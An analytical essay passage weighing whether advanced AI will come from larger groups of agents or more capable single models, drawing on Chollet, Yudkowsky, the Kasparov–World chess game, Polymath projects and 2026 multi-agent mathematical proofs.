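*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the boldest recent defence of premise 2. It argues that each earlier leap in intelligence created a new social unit of thought rather than upgrading individual minds. Primate intelligence, the paper says, grew with the size of social groups. Language then let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member could. In its example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the economy, so the accounting system was in practice more intelligent than he was.

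They expect the next leap to be social too, with billions of people working alongside hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem would copy itself, give the copies different subtasks and combine their results. They compare this to the growth of a city, and think that policies meant to prevent a single giant mind may be aimed at something that will never exist.

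Primates are a poor example for the claim that individual minds did not improve. The cited research, by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, linked larger groups to a larger neocortex, which is an improvement in the individual brain. Even that link is in dispute, since DeCasien and colleagues (2017) found that diet predicted primate brain size better than group size did. Writing and bureaucracy are better examples, because human brains have changed little in the past 5,000 years. But people used institutions partly because they had no way to improve their brains. AI developers can improve both the individual AIs and the way they are organised, so we can't tell from history which will matter more.

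Evans and colleagues also want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They argue that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. This is only partly true, because courts also restrict who can fill each role. A judge may not try a sibling, for example. If copies of one model filled all the roles, they would have the same blind spots. Evans and colleagues partly meet this objection by proposing that governments run AI systems with distinct values to check the systems of companies and of other branches of government.

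In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a blog post he describes as friendly chatter, Holme replies that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. He cites the diminishing returns to academic research. He raises the possibility, without claiming to know, that a surplus of collective intelligence brought humanity to its present knowledge, which developers then fed into AI, and that collective intelligence and stupidity now balance. In that case, neither people nor AI agents would get much further. He suggests that people find out whether this is so before going ahead, and stop arguing from analogies with human society, since AI may soon develop in ways that make the comparison pointless.

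Since 2025, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so mathematics has no such wall, though other fields may. His advice about analogies is sound if the analogy is the whole argument. But an analogy can also suggest which arrangements to test, as it did when researchers gave hidden-profile tasks to language models.

### Can one mind outrun a civilisation?

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argues in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that there will be no sudden leap to superintelligence. He holds that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools, science and other people, so a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would achieve little. In his view, no individual could build an AI more intelligent than a person, and "it is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI". By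 the same reasoning, no single AI could build one more intelligent than itself. Chollet expects AI to contribute to civilisation's existing efforts to improve its tools, and progress to remain gradual.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that Chollet's argument depends on the false premise that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has. People developed the game of Go over many generations and recorded what they learned. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and no human games, and after three days of playing against itself it played better than any human. Yudkowsky also doubts that we can predict how AI will scale from human teams, because every new person has to learn from the beginning.

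Go suits Yudkowsky's argument unusually well because a program can play millions of games in a short time, and the rules determine who won each one. An AI that designs medicines has no such instant and perfect feedback. Yudkowsky expects some delay of this kind. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, but could not do new physics or biology experiments, progress might be only 50 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, that would mean about 2 percent of the original work did not speed up at all.

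Chollet's argument is also weaker against a group of AIs than against a single one. If civilisation can build what no individual can, then a million AI instances with access to books, computers and one another might be able to build it too. They would have many of the resources that he thinks make people intelligent. He can still argue that communication, experiments and other bottlenecks would slow them down, but he doesn't measure by how much.

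Yudkowsky considers the difference between a group and an individual unimportant if a hundred agents pursue a goal as coherently as one would. But he thinks people rarely manage this. "Humans often just don't agglomerate very efficiently", he writes, citing a chess game as evidence.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game online against anyone who wanted to take part. Each side had a day for each move, and his opponents chose theirs by vote. More than 50,000 people voted during the game, according to Microsoft, which organised it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky concludes that one brain beat a group with thousands of times as much brain matter, presumably because speech is too slow to join many brains.

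Kasparov's game against the World was closer to a match between two small teams than to one person against thousands. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90 to 95 percent of voters saw only the moves recommended by four young players whom Microsoft had appointed as coaches. Most of the analysis came from a core of 10 to 20 people on a bulletin board. Kasparov had strong players and a chess program to help him, and he could read the World's public discussions.

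In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen draws almost the opposite lesson, that the World team played better than any of its members could have. He gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach. She read the bulletin board, corresponded with grandmasters, and published a tree of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for and against each. People could see which lines others had refuted and work on the rest. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended. In an earlier game without this kind of coordination, the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a World team.

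A single game is weak evidence for Nielsen's claim. A chess player who commented on his essay put Kasparov's rating about 150 points above that of Alexander Khalifman, a grandmaster who was sending Krush ideas. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is d points weaker can expect a score of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With d at 150, that is 0.30 per game, so Khalifman alone would have had a reasonable chance of a draw. The slow format also helped the World, because its members could consult books and move pieces around on a board. Nobody had the strongest members play Kasparov separately under the same conditions.

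The World's worst problems came from the vote. Suppose half of 5,000 voters choose at random among 30 legal moves, while the other half split evenly between two sensible ones. Each sensible move gets at least 1,250 votes and each silly one about 83. Voting easily removes silly moves, but it can't show which of two plausible moves is better if most voters have not seen the analysis. At move 51, participants on the bulletin board strongly preferred one move, but a weaker one narrowly won amid claims of ballot stuffing. At move 52 the vote again went against their choice. According to analysis after the game, the World's position was still a theoretical draw until a mistake at move 54. When a late email kept Krush's advice from the voters at move 58, the World's game was already lost in theory, though hard for Kasparov to win in practice.

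### Polymath and the gaps between primes

Mathematicians have also tried open collaboration, with more success. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that anyone who fills a fixed share of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board, however small the share, must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. The existing proof used advanced methods from another field. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments and found a more elementary proof, which they published under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

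In a later Polymath project, it is easier to separate the group's contributions from those of individuals. Individuals found the new methods, and the groups used them to prove much stronger results than the inventors had. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes differ by at most 70 million. A Polymath group improved his method and lowered this bound to 4,680. James Maynard then reached 600 by himself with a different method, and another Polymath group combined the approaches to reach 246.

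Polymath's members could correct a wrong suggestion as soon as someone spotted the error, and nobody had to use it in the meantime. The World had to play a move every day and could not take it back, so one bad vote could lose the game. Also, the people who judged a step in a Polymath proof had usually followed the argument, while most of the World's voters had not read the analysis. These differences come from the task and the rules, so they would matter for AI groups too.

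In both cases, a few dozen people at most did the main work, although thousands voted on the moves against Kasparov and anyone could join Polymath. Neither case shows what thousands of people could do if they all contributed to one hard problem, so the two cases give little direct support to premise 3 at the scale a collective superintelligence would require. Several other Polymath projects ended without solving their problems.

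### Ten thousand agents on one problem

AI developers have now run groups of that size. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, in which a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, develops a vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time.

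OpenAI began with several groups of agents, all running a new model that was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Agents could send messages within their group, run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass the most useful ideas from each group to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start.

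The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. If about 10,000 agents worked throughout, each sent about three messages an hour. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post by Willison (2026), estimates that the tokens for all the problems attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

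It is unclear how much of the success came from exchanging ideas. The groups all started with much the same information, and talking added little under those conditions in the experiments by He and colleagues. But after two days of separate work, the groups would have had different partial results, much as participants in a hidden-profile task have different facts, and sharing those results could have helped a great deal. OpenAI says that staff guided the successful group in this way, but it does not report how groups without such guidance did.

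The stronger model probably mattered too. OpenAI launched the effort partly because the model's test results had suddenly improved, and it gave the agents a further trained version while they worked. Its account includes no run of GPT-6 Astra under the same arrangement for comparison. During the search, the agents checked their work themselves and with programs they ran. GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, only after the agents had found it, so formal checking does not explain how they found it. The translation took another 17 hours.

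People outside OpenAI may also have contributed. Willison recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year with help from Claude and Codex, and that OpenAI started after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. If so, the model learned something from another team that would not appear in any record of the agents' messages. The mathematician Peter Woit urged people to ask exactly how OpenAI had done it in *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post about the proof.

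### Smaller groups and single partnerships

A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a smaller effort on the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the zeros of a certain function that matter for the distribution of primes lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of them. An unreleased version of Claude first tried 650 ideas for proving the whole hypothesis, without success. A member of staff told it to try again. Over a day and a half, it coordinated about 60 subagents, which tested ideas against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they raised the proven share to at least 67.2 percent.

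Anthropic says both sessions used the same version of Claude, so a stronger model does not explain why the second attempt did better. The subagents may explain it, but the second attempt also went much deeper, and the staff member's repeated encouragement seems to have reduced Claude's doubts that it could succeed. Luck may also have helped. The two sessions used 31 million tokens, about a four-thousandth of what OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes.

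The new bound came from combining recent work by two sets of mathematicians with a paper from 2000. In human science, such a combination often depends on people from different specialities meeting or reading each other's papers. A single model may already have been trained on all of the papers involved. Ideas still have to be combined, as the theory of the collective brain holds, but this can happen within one model.

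The clearest case for dividing work is another project from August. According to Anthropic, a team of Claude agents working in parallel spent eleven days translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The job suits a large group because it divides into many smaller theorems, and Lean can check each proof separately. But Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so the agents reviewed one another's statements.

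Other results came from one person working with a model. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea in algebra, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. In November he and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. By his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Claude may have used many agents to write so much code, but the published accounts credit a person and a model with the main ideas. On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger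 solution to Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

### What the proofs mean for the social account

These results support a modest version of Evans and colleagues' claim. Developers do get useful work from large groups of agents, and the groups in the best-documented cases pooled partial results and checked each other. The results do not support the stronger claim that more powerful AI will come from richer social systems rather than from a more capable single system. OpenAI changed the model and the organisation together, so its results can't be credited to the organisation alone, and some of the year's most famous proofs came from one person working with one model.

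Evans and colleagues could reply that a person with a model is a "centaur", their term for a mixed team, and that even a single reasoning model contains a society of thought. But if a group of 10,000, a pair and a single model all count as social, no result could contradict the theory, and it wouldn't help developers decide whether to spend money on a better model or a larger group.

OpenAI's result is relevant to the standard that Genewein and colleagues set, because a group of AI agents took less than four days to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. But the standard covers virtually all tasks, and mathematics suits AI groups especially well because they can work without laboratories or customers and can check a finished proof step by step. A group that does well in mathematics may still struggle to run a factory or predict the effects of a new law.

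Separating the causes would take an experiment. A developer could run an older and a newer model on the same unsolved problem, testing each model once with agents that exchange ideas and once with agents that work separately. Every run would use the same number of tokens and the same final check. At the price Willison used, four runs as large as the Navier–Stokes effort would cost about $26 million. The developer would have to repeat the runs on other problems, because a single success or failure could be due to chance.
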